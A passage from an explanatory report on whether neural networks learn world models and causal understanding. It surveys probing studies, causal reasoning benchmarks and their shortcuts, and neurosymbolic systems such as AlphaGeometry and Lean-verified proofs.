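For the door, with goals of 101 steps and a robot that succeeds only half as often as it could (δ = 0.5), the error is at most 0.09. With goals of 10,001 steps, it is less than 0.01. So even a mediocre agent must have accurate knowledge of its environment if it can pursue very long goals. An agent that only cares about the immediate result of its next action needs to know only which action is best, and the theorem's second part shows that its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

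No real agent is equally competent at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that an imperfect agent cannot meet a single failure rate for all goals, but that good performance on a suitable subset guarantees an accurate model of the part of the environment involved. Richens and colleagues similarly found, in an experiment with 20 states and five actions, that the model extracted from their agents became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though they failed completely at some goals.

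Such a model covers the effects of the agent's own actions, which belong to the level of doing in Pearl's hierarchy. It may still lack the causal relations between things that change at the same time. An agent could predict perfectly how two lamps will respond to each button it can press without knowing which lamp controls the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

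None of this shows that a system trained only on text acquires a causal model. During that training, a language model has no goals and takes no actions in the world it reads about. The theorems become more relevant when developers train it further as an agent, for example by letting it edit and run programs and see the results. If it then succeeds at long tasks, we have reason to think that it can predict the effects of its edits. The proof doesn't strictly apply, since nobody sees the full state of a large computer system, and success with software would tell us little about whether the model has causal knowledge of other things, such as bears.

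### A board inside the network

Researchers have also looked for world models directly, by examining networks trained on sequences from a small world with known rules. The best-known example is the Othello network in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who encloses a row of the opponent's discs turns them over. Li and colleagues chose Othello because its rules are simple but there are far too many possible games to memorise.

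Researchers trained a network of the type used in language models to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "D3, C5". The network never received a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, which means it somehow kept track of which discs had turned over.

To find out how, Li and colleagues used a probe, a small separate program trained to extract a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. Here it extracted whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. They then changed the numbers until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour. The network now predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to it, so it had been using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

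Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a much simpler probe works if it reads each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models of different designs and concluded that all had learned the board layout. Probes have also found structure in models trained on ordinary text. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) gives geographical coordinates as an example, but describes the models as "often reactive rather than truly predictive".

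Othello is an easy case for learning causes from observation. The list of moves records every action and completely determines the board, so no hidden factors can distort what the network learns.

### What a probe can prove

A successful probe proves that the network's numbers contain information about a fact in a form the probe can extract. It doesn't prove that the network worked out the fact, because the probe is also trained. A sufficiently powerful probe given only the list of moves could learn to work out the board position itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, which can compute little on their own.

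The information may also be present without affecting what the network does. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) therefore counts a network as having a world model only if a probe can recover the relevant property of the world and changing the network's representation of that property changes its predictions. The paper tests both requirements on a map of connected points that the model has to infer from its input, and reports that a few worked examples lead models to use the map. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes representations that become readable before they have any effect.

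A simple probe of a language model's internal numbers can give far more accurate answers than the model itself. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tests eight chatbot-style models on 80 causal questions whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, the probe could read the answer that the evidence supports at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only about half the time. The models may work out the answer and then fail to express it, or the probe may combine pieces of information that the models never combine. When the researchers passed the same internal numbers straight to the model's own output stage, accuracy was barely above chance, so the model was at least not using them as an answer at that point.

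An experiment like Li and colleagues', in which researchers change the representation and the output changes accordingly, is much better evidence. But it shows only that the network uses the representation for the task tested. A network might keep just enough information about the board to predict legal moves, and none that would help answer a different question about the same game.

### Taxis in Manhattan

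A network can do well on a test of its predictions despite serious gaps in its model of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and a move is legal if the column has room. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

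The main experiment used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, wrote each one as a series of turns, and trained networks to predict the next turn. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was possible, and they usually found the shortest route. The taxi's current position also seemed to be recoverable from the networks' activations with a probe.

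Vafa and colleagues then applied two stricter tests. If two routes end at the same intersection, a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. If they end at different intersections, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. The networks did badly. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' predictions contained streets with impossible directions and others that passed over neighbouring blocks.

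When the taxi had to take a detour, these errors often kept the networks from finding a valid route, whereas a driver with a map would plan another route. Networks trained on random routes recovered much more of the true map than those trained only on efficient ones. This fits the argument about intervention, because random turns show where streets lead even if efficient routes never use them.

### From Kepler to Newton

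In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately but could not explain them. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the orbits and applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts as well as Kepler will arrive at Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

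They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet, which according to Newton is proportional to the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. Given 1% of the correct forces for our own solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they used software that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. It found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave the same task to a model that received the true masses, positions and speeds, the software recovered Newton's law every time.

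This comparison is somewhat unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network had little chance to learn that mass, which the force is proportional to. But the network had plenty of information about distances, and three of the five formulas still didn't include distance.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to Othello. They trained networks briefly on new questions whose answers depended only on the board, and checked whether two games that led to the same board got the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the type used in language models scored 0.70 after learning to predict moves, and 0.71 without that training. In another test, a network that had to reconstruct the whole board often got it wrong, but the board it produced allowed the same next moves as the real one. This is compatible with Li and colleagues'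 result. The network uses a board to predict moves, but training rewards it only for the parts of the board that affect the next move.

These networks were small and saw only one kind of data, whereas large language models train on text about almost everything, including Newton's law. They may do better, but it would be hard to tell whether a correct answer came from an inner model of the physics or from a textbook. More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem in the experiment with orbits, which used 20 billion items. Building assumptions into the network has worked. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Pablo Lemos and others, in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the network that predicted orbits failed and argues for guiding such networks with built-in assumptions.

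### Soup on the table

All of these tests compare networks with a perfect model of a small world. People may not have such models of everyday life either. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short causal puzzles. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the task is to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly everybody got this right. When the soup was on the table instead, many people still answered that it would get warmer, and so did many models. People got 71% of the puzzles right overall and tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same puzzle again.

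Studdiford and Lupyan then found two kinds of units inside the models. Some responded to the particular things in a puzzle, such as soup, and others to its causal structure. Disturbing the first kind did more to reduce the resemblance between the models' answers and people's. Studdiford and Lupyan infer that people, too, rely heavily on pattern matching when they reason about everyday causes.

The result concerns what makes models answer like people, not what makes them answer correctly. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, two of the strongest models in the study, got 87% and 90% of the puzzles right, but their answers were less like people's. They may rely more on the causal structure of a puzzle, or they may have learned more patterns.

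## How well do language models handle cause and effect in tests?

Researchers test language models with questions that seem to require an understanding of cause and effect. Scores on many of these tests have risen past 90%, but researchers have then often found that a program could reach the same score through shortcuts that don't require that understanding. The newest tests rule out several of these shortcuts. The best models of late 2026 do well on them when the data are sufficient to answer the question, but many fail to notice when the data are insufficient.

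### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentence pairs like Winograd's about the councilmen, and named it after Winograd. One of the best-known items is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

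Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern wanted items that a program could not solve from word statistics. They rejected pairs such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and the same sentence ending in "carcinogenic". Pills don't get pregnant, so a program could tell what "they" refers to just by knowing which words go together. But trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so it seemed that a program would have to know how one thing fits inside another.

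At a competition in 2016, the best program got 58% of the problems right, not much better than guessing. Two years later the Google researchers Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le wrote out each sentence twice, replacing the pronoun with each possible answer, such as "the trophy" and "the suitcase" for "it", and picked the version that a language model rated more probable. This simple method got about 64% right. In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI paid online workers to write about 44,000 similar problems, trained a language model on them, and reached 90% on Levesque's collection.

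*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a later history of the test by Davis, Morgenstern and three other researchers, accepted that programs had beaten the test but not that they had common sense. The same models still made mistakes about everyday life that no adult would make. The collection had only 273 problems, many of them available on the web, and some gave away the answer through word associations despite rules against this. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues counted a pair as solved only if a model got both sentences right, and the scores fell considerably. Levesque had assumed that a program would need a person's knowledge to find the right noun, but the scores could not show whether a program had used such knowledge.

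### Naming causes and calculating effects

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models the names of two variables, such as a town's altitude and its average temperature, and asked which one causes the other. GPT-4 chose correctly 97% of the time without seeing any measurements, about 13 percentage points better than the best programs that used them. However, the test covered knowledge that people had already written down, and Kıcıman's team found that GPT-4 could recite parts of the test set from memory.

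They also reported 92% on CRASS, a set of counterfactual questions. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) point out in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey of such tests, that a typical CRASS item has one premise and asks what would have happened without it. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles several interacting causes. The survey also describes tests in which GPT models identified causes where there were none. One possible reason is that people often write that one event led to another but rarely write that two events were unrelated.

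Zhijing Jin and colleagues wanted questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge. For their test CLadder (2023), a program picks a small causal diagram and a set of probabilities, turns them into a story, and calculates the answer with Pearl's formulas. It produced about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on all three levels of his hierarchy. In one of them, some unobserved factor may influence both who takes a drug and who gets freckles:

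| | Took the drug | Had freckles |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom doctors assigned to the drug | 59% | 29% |
| Other patients | 18% | 30% |

In one test question, the model must decide whether taking a drug makes freckles more likely. Comparing people who took the drug with those who didn't would be misleading because of an unobserved factor. But assignment to the drug raised the share who took it by 41 points and lowered the share with freckles by 1 point. If assignment affected freckles only through the drug, taking the drug lowers the chance of freckles by 1/0.41, or about 2.4 points, so the answer is no. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4 originally scored 62% on CLadder and the older model LLaMA scored 44%, while random guessing would score 50%.

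In another test from 2023, Corr2Cause, Jin's group stated only correlations and asked what causes what. For example, suppose that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and that nothing outside the system influences them. Then A and B must both cause C, because they would be correlated with each other if C caused both, or if one caused C and C caused the other. None of the 17 models tested did much better than guessing. Models that the group trained on such problems improved greatly, but did much worse again when the problems were rephrased or the variables renamed.

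### A score of 87% without the causes

By 2026, GPT-5.5 could answer 95% of CLadder's questions correctly if it reasoned in writing first. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues argue that this is not good evidence of causal reasoning. They used Jin's program to generate 9,866 questions, so that memorising old answers would not help. But the program builds every question in the same few ways, and the wording often gives away the answer. One type of question describes two things that both influence a third, and asks whether one of the two affects the other. The answer is always no, whatever the numbers. For questions about the effect of an action, a model can nearly always find the answer by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question uses the word "increase" or "decrease".

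Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines many yes-or-no checks, on features such as the length of the question, the presence of certain words and the order of the numbers. It answered 87% of the questions correctly. They then gave five leading language models versions of the questions with information removed. Deleting the description of what affects what lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points. Deleting the probabilities made the answer impossible to calculate, but the models still did 11 to 21 points better than chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2 from always right to always wrong.

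Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned the patterns during training, since copies of CLadder are widely available online. They showed how easily this can happen by training small models on 16,000 CLadder questions. All of them then scored above 94%, including one that had previously scored close to chance.

The results don't entirely fit this explanation. If a model had learned the patterns, it should do best on the questions that the wording alone decides. The random forest got all of these right, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70%, even with written reasoning. Written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81% to 95%, which suggests it was calculating something. And when no hidden factor is involved, comparing the two probabilities is the correct method, so a model that uses it isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. The study still shows that a program with no concept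 of causes can get a high CLadder score, so the score alone is no longer evidence of causal reasoning.

Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model scored between 49% and 52%, about chance, while the random forest trained only on CLadder got 79%. This counts against the language models, but it's strange because they get 95% on similar calculations. The models had to answer in one word, and may also have interpreted the questions differently from the people who wrote them. The forest had learned from CLadder's answers how such questions are meant to be read.

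### Replacing the familiar words

A model could answer a question about smoking and cancer correctly without using the numbers in it. To find out how often this happens, Yu and Zhou replaced the variable names with placeholders such as X1 and left the rest of each question unchanged. On CLadder's questions about actions, the average score of nine large models fell from 64% to 57%. The drop was largest for topics where most people have strong expectations, such as vaccines. On CRASS, the average fell from 92% to 62%.

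Some of this loss occurred because replacing words with placeholders garbled the questions or removed information needed to answer them. Yu and Zhou's program replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so one question gives probabilities for people who "drink coffee" and then asks whether "X2 coffee" will increase the chance of something. In another, the final question uses the placeholder for the treatment where it should use the one for freckles. For CRASS, the program replaced every noun. In a made-up item of this sort, a man drank a glass of poison, and the question is what would have happened if he had drunk water. Nobody could answer it with X3 in place of poison and X4 in place of water.

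The models also had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, lost only 3 points on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues found no loss for GPT-5.5 with reasoning on the versions of CLadder that Jin's group had published. It scored 94% when the variables had invented names and 95% when the facts contradicted common sense. Familiar words make a large difference for models that answer immediately, but apparently very little for a strong model that reasons first.

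Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested the effect of a name more cleanly. They gave older models data about a drink that was either good or bad for people's health, and called it either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name in all four combinations of name and health effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always concluded that the drink was beneficial. Each model was right in two of the four cases, and none based its answers on the data.

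### Reading one story at three levels

For *METER* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues collected 4,145 short passages, mostly from news and Wikipedia, and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each. In one passage, a man has a blocked artery, and part of his heart muscle dies during four hours without treatment. The questions are what caused the poor blood supply, what will happen if doctors reopen the artery, and whether less muscle would have died if they had found the blockage at the first examination. Using the same passage for all three questions makes it easier to compare the levels of causal reasoning they test.

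| | Cause in the passage | Effect of an action | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 82% | 73% |
| Five students | 96% | 93% | 91% |

To reduce the chance that models could answer from memory, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two other models about each cause and effect without the passage, and kept only the pairs that all three judged unrelated. This selected cases where the models' general knowledge suggests the wrong answer, which may have made the exam harder for models than for people. The students answered only 100 of the items.

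On the counterfactual questions, 43% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors were statements that the passage doesn't support, and only 6% reversed cause and effect. One example is the answer that reopening the artery will restore blood flow and halve the death rate. The death rate claim is plausible, but the passage gives no such figure. Many of the errors that METER counts against causal reasoning are therefore failures to keep to the passage. Li and colleagues raised the scores of the smaller model they examined by 2.5 to 4.6 points, depending on the level, by marking the relevant sentences for it.

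### With and without a calculator

A language model analysing the kidney stone figures has to recognise that stone size matters and do the arithmetic, and a wrong answer may come from failing at either. To separate the two, Du and colleagues gave models tables of more than 500 rows and compared their answers with and without the option of writing a program. The 75 questions covered common traps, including Simpson's paradox. Another model graded the answers against a scoring guide, and its marks on a sample were close to those given by three statistics students.

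On questions about confounding and similar biases, letting models write code raised GPT-4.1's score from 17% to 47%. The score of o4-mini, the best model in the study, rose from 41% to 62%. Without code, many of their failures came from trouble reading raw tables and had little to do with causal reasoning. Small models gained nothing or got worse with code, because their programs often didn't run.

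Hints raised scores more than code did. For example, the easiest version of the question on Simpson's paradox names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all topics, o4-mini scored 61% on the easiest versions and 18% on the hardest without code, and 57% and 33% with code. Models of that generation were much better at carrying out a causal analysis than at recognizing that one was needed.

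A model that writes code to analyse data can still answer from memory. For decades, economists have tested statistical methods on data from an American job-training experiment that Robert LaLonde analysed in 1986. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) notes that a model may recite the published effect on earnings, $1,794, instead of estimating it. A test therefore needs either a check that the model calculated its answer or data that nobody has published.

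### The newest models

*CausalDS* (2026), by Leban, Saarinen and Sun, tests models on newly generated data. A program creates a random causal diagram, has a language model write a realistic story around it, and produces a matching table of data. The program often replaces an important variable with several inaccurate measurements of it, as happens in real research. The model being tested can write and run programs but has no internet access. Some questions can't be answered from the data, and the correct response is to say so.

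Leban and colleagues gave twelve models a 100-task exam with a realistic mix of problems and a harder one with 200 tasks. On the first, GPT-6 Astra made 96% of the yes-or-no decisions correctly, including whether to decline to answer. These are some of the results of the harder exam:

| | Decisions right, average | Decisions right in all three attempts | Typical error in numerical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
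| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 87% | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85% | 81% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84% | 81% | 0.14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 68% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 64% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 47% | 32% | 1.02 |

The errors in the last column are relative to the size of the quantity, so 0 is perfect. Every model could work out from the story what affects what, which would have been a serious test a few years earlier, but the models differed in what they did next. Some answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly but declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones.

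In one story, farmers receive a subsidy that encourages them to irrigate, and the question is how irrigation affects soil erosion. Nobody has measured how easily water drains through the soil, which influences both the farmers' decisions and the erosion. The subsidy changes what some farmers do, so it gives some information about their fields, but it doesn't reveal the average effect across all fields, including those of farmers who would irrigate anyway or never would. The models' most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be determined from the data when it couldn't, usually because of a variable like this subsidy.

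All twelve models were also overconfident. Leban and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it less often. In three-quarters of the misses, the model had estimated the effect well but made the range too narrow.

These exams use data that already exist, whereas *CausalGame* (2026) has models investigate 14 fictional worlds interactively, with noisy measurements, and scores the causal claims in their reports. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 69 points and GPT-5.5 averaged 58, the same as the much smaller GPT-5 mini. In two of the worlds, none of the three averaged above 33. All three models are older than the best models tested on CausalDS, so the newest ones may do better.

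### Two causes of one effect

Suppose a car won't start, and the only possible causes are a flat battery and an empty tank. Each happens on one morning in ten, independently of the other, and either is enough to stop the car. If the tank is full, the battery must be flat. If the tank is empty, that already explains the problem, and the probability of a flat battery goes back to 0.1. Psychologists call this explaining away. It is a good test of causal understanding because someone who only associated car problems with one another would think an empty tank made a flat battery more likely.

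People explain away too weakly, meaning that learning of one cause lowers their belief in another by less than it should. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) gave models the same problems that undergraduates had answered in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro didn't do it at all. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) measured how much more probable one cause is judged to be when the other is absent than when it is present. The correct difference is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 in the car example, but it need not be so high in the paper's problems. There, the difference was about 0.1 for people and typically much larger for the models. People also tend to believe that independent causes go together even before they know about the effect, a mistake that only a minority of the models made.

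Explaining away is a textbook topic, so the models' training data may include many examples of it. The comparison still shows that a model doesn't have to repeat the errors of the people who wrote its training text.

Studdiford and Lupyan, who gave people and models the puzzle about soup on the table, also changed single objects in their puzzles. When Ali turned on the stove while coffee stood on the table, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% answered correctly. One of the models they studied most closely was even more sensitive to such changes. A model that succeeds with coffee and fails with stew therefore behaves rather like a person, though that doesn't make it reliable.

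### Doubtful answer keys

The stew question may also be badly written. Readers usually assume that a story mentions the stove for a reason, and that someone who turns it on near a stew is about to heat the stew. If over 99% of people give the "wrong" answer, they have probably understood the situation differently from the researchers.

Experts can also disagree about the right answer. Du and colleagues asked models whether real figures on Dutch research grants showed bias against women. The models either found bias or suspected Simpson's paradox, and Du and colleagues marked both answers wrong, since a closer analysis supports neither. But when the original study came out in 2015, the statistician Casper Albers argued in the same journal that the apparent bias was a case of Simpson's paradox.

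CLadder and CausalDS mark different answers as correct for the same kind of question. In CLadder's freckles question, the doctors' assignment has the same role as the subsidy in the irrigation story. It changes the behaviour of some patients, while others would take the drug anyway or never take it. CLadder's formula assumes that the drug has the same effect on everyone, and its answer is right if that is true. CausalDS doesn't allow that assumption, so its correct answer is that the data can't determine the average effect. A model could therefore lose marks on CLadder for being careful about assumptions, or on CausalDS for using CLadder's formula.

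### Telling reasoning from recall

A model can score well on one exam by reasoning about causes, remembering answers or recognising patterns, but a combination of results could show whether it is reasoning. One sign of reasoning would be a score that stays the same when invented names replace familiar ones and the questions remain readable. GPT-5.5 passed this check on CLadder. Leban and colleagues also found that changing only the story and the names left scores on CausalDS stable.

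Another sign would be that a model declines to answer when it lacks the necessary information. Models answered CLadder's questions even without the probabilities, but the format called for a yes or a no. A fairer test offers "the data can't settle this" as an answer, as CausalDS does.

A model's success on a second exam is weaker evidence of a general causal skill than it seems. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write causal systems as programs with meaningless variable names, so that running a program gave the right answer to any question about its system. Training on these systems improved models on medical problems they hadn't seen and on exams that other researchers had built. The models may well have learned a general skill, especially as the training used no medical facts. But Clarke and colleagues found that training on 4,000 CLadder questions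 raised one model from 50% to 72% on CounterBench, and their random forest transferred even better. If two exams have similar phrasing, a program can use the same tricks on both. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the question generator secret, or at least reporting how well a simple program does after training on public examples.

The most direct test would keep the numbers the same and change only the causes. In the kidney stone table, for example, the better operation can depend on whether the rows stand for stone size or for a later infection. Researchers could generate thousands of pairs of such questions with new numbers and invented names and, as Elazar did with Winograd's sentences, give credit for a pair only if the model answers both questions correctly. A model that had only learned what people usually conclude from such tables would recommend the same operation both times.

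## How have learned and symbolic systems been combined, and how well does it work?

Language models read ordinary English far better than Cyc or OpenCog did, while solvers and proof assistants rarely make logical mistakes. A neurosymbolic system combines a trained network with symbolic parts to try to get both advantages. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the number of papers on the idea began to grow rapidly around 2021, and that the term is still loosely defined. The best results come from mathematics and software, where a program can check an answer exactly. In most of the successful hybrids, the network interprets the question and proposes ideas, while the symbolic part calculates or checks.

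In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted hybrids into six types according to how the parts fit together:

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| A network takes in symbols, such as words, and puts out symbols | Any language model |
| A symbolic program calls a network for help | AlphaGo, which searches through possible moves in Go and uses networks to pick promising ones |
| A network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them | A program that recognises the objects in a picture and answers questions about them by logic |
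| A symbolic program produces the examples on which a network trains | A network that learns to solve equations from automatically generated solutions |
| Designers build rules into the network or its training goal | A network that loses marks for calling something an otter but not a mammal |
| A network calls a symbolic reasoner in the middle of its own work | A chatbot that writes and runs a program to answer a question |

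Kautz expected the most from the last of these. Real systems often fit several rows, and even an ordinary language model is a hybrid under this scheme, because words are symbols. To find out how much each part of a system contributes, we have to remove it and test what the system can still do.

### Adding a midpoint

Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGeometry, which it published in January 2024. The program solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Its developers included Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, who had earlier used a language model on Winograd's sentence pairs. AlphaGeometry combines a small language model with a symbolic engine that derives everything it can from the given facts. Suppose the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too:

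1. The engine applies its rules to the triangle but gets nowhere, because the diagram has too few points.
2. The language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now knows that BD = CD and AB = AC, and the side AD belongs to both halves. So the triangles ABD and ACD have the same three sides and are congruent.
4. The angles at B and C are therefore equal, and the engine stops.

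In harder problems the engine gets stuck again, and the model suggests another point. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, since the engine does every step of the reasoning. The developers had no large collection of human proofs in a suitable form, so they ran the engine on random diagrams and trained the model on the resulting 100 million examples.

They tested several versions on 30 olympiad problems from 2000 to 2022.

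| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules of thumb for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

An average gold medallist would have solved about 26 of the 30 problems. The symbolic engine did more than check here, since it solved nearly half of them without help. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues combined a similar engine with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 21 on a laptop, without a neural network. AlphaGeometry's advantage over the best purely symbolic method was therefore much smaller than it first appeared. Neither its network nor its engine had to understand English, because people had rewritten every problem in the engine's notation.

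### Olympiad medals with and without a checker

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in the proof assistant Lean. A network proposes steps, Lean accepts or rejects them, and training rewards the network for each finished proof. To get enough practice material, the developers had a language model translate about a million problems from English into Lean, which produced tens of millions of formal statements. Many of the translations were faulty, but this did little harm, because the network could still practice on a mistranslated problem and any proof that Lean accepted was still correct.

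At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. An improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some of the proofs took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours.

A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, with language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit and without a proof assistant. Lean-based systems from Harmonic and ByteDance also solved five of the six problems that year, so the formal approach still worked, but it was no longer necessary for competition mathematics.

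The remaining difference was who checked the answers. Olympiad officials graded Google's proofs, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. People can check six proofs of a few pages each.

### Seventeen million lines

They cannot do it for the longest proofs that AI now produces. In September 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) described how Anthropic's Claude had put Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Mathematicians had already accepted that proof. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are spread out.

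The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge explained that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the Lean community certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which follow questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

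1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. Does the code prove this statement and not merely a similar one? Two independent tools compared them and found that they were identical.
4. Could a flaw in Lean have let a false step through? Several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of these come with proofs of their own that they can't accept a false one.

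People had to judge only the first point, which concerns a few lines, and programs could do the rest. This makes a proof assistant much more useful than a second language model for checking a language model's work, because nobody has to trust the model or its explanation.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written the ordinary way. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's proof within hours.

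Lean's check does not help anyone understand why the hypothesis is true. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks of all 175,187 files, then began writing an explanation with the help of three AI models. His draft, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), is 265 pages long and still reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. A group at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, and the new version passed the same kinds of check. The shorter proof may be easier to explain, but a person is still unlikely to read all of it.

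### Proving that software won't crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) extends the same division of labour to ordinary software. Programmers often test a library by fuzzing, which means feeding it random inputs and seeing whether it crashes. Fuzzing can try only a tiny sample, because the number of different inputs below 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Anthropic and its partner company, Theorem, turned existing fuzz tests into statements about every input below that size and had Claude write the proofs.

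Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs covering 123 widely used open-source libraries (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that Claude also patched bugs it found. Rocq, the proof assistant behind the CompCert compiler, checked the proofs. CompCert's own proof took years, so the time saved is very large.

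EconoTimes also notes that the proofs cover only 239 entry points, for programs that do one thing at a time on a modelled RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. They do not rule out other bugs. A program that never crashes may still return the wrong answer, and no proof will reveal this unless someone has specified the right answer.

Writing that statement is now the hard part, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in saying so, but a simple example supports their point. Suppose we want a program that sorts a list of names, and we ask for a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so we also have to require that the output contains the same names as the input. For a program that handles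 insurance claims, the list of such requirements could be very long, and the people who know them usually state them in English.

Tolmach and Klaus are more positive about finding mistakes. Boris Cherny, who leads development of Anthropic's coding agent, asked a model to restate some of the company's code in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 bug fixes. An incomplete specification is enough for this, because a failed proof can reveal a bug even if the specification leaves other things out.

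### Kings and mothers

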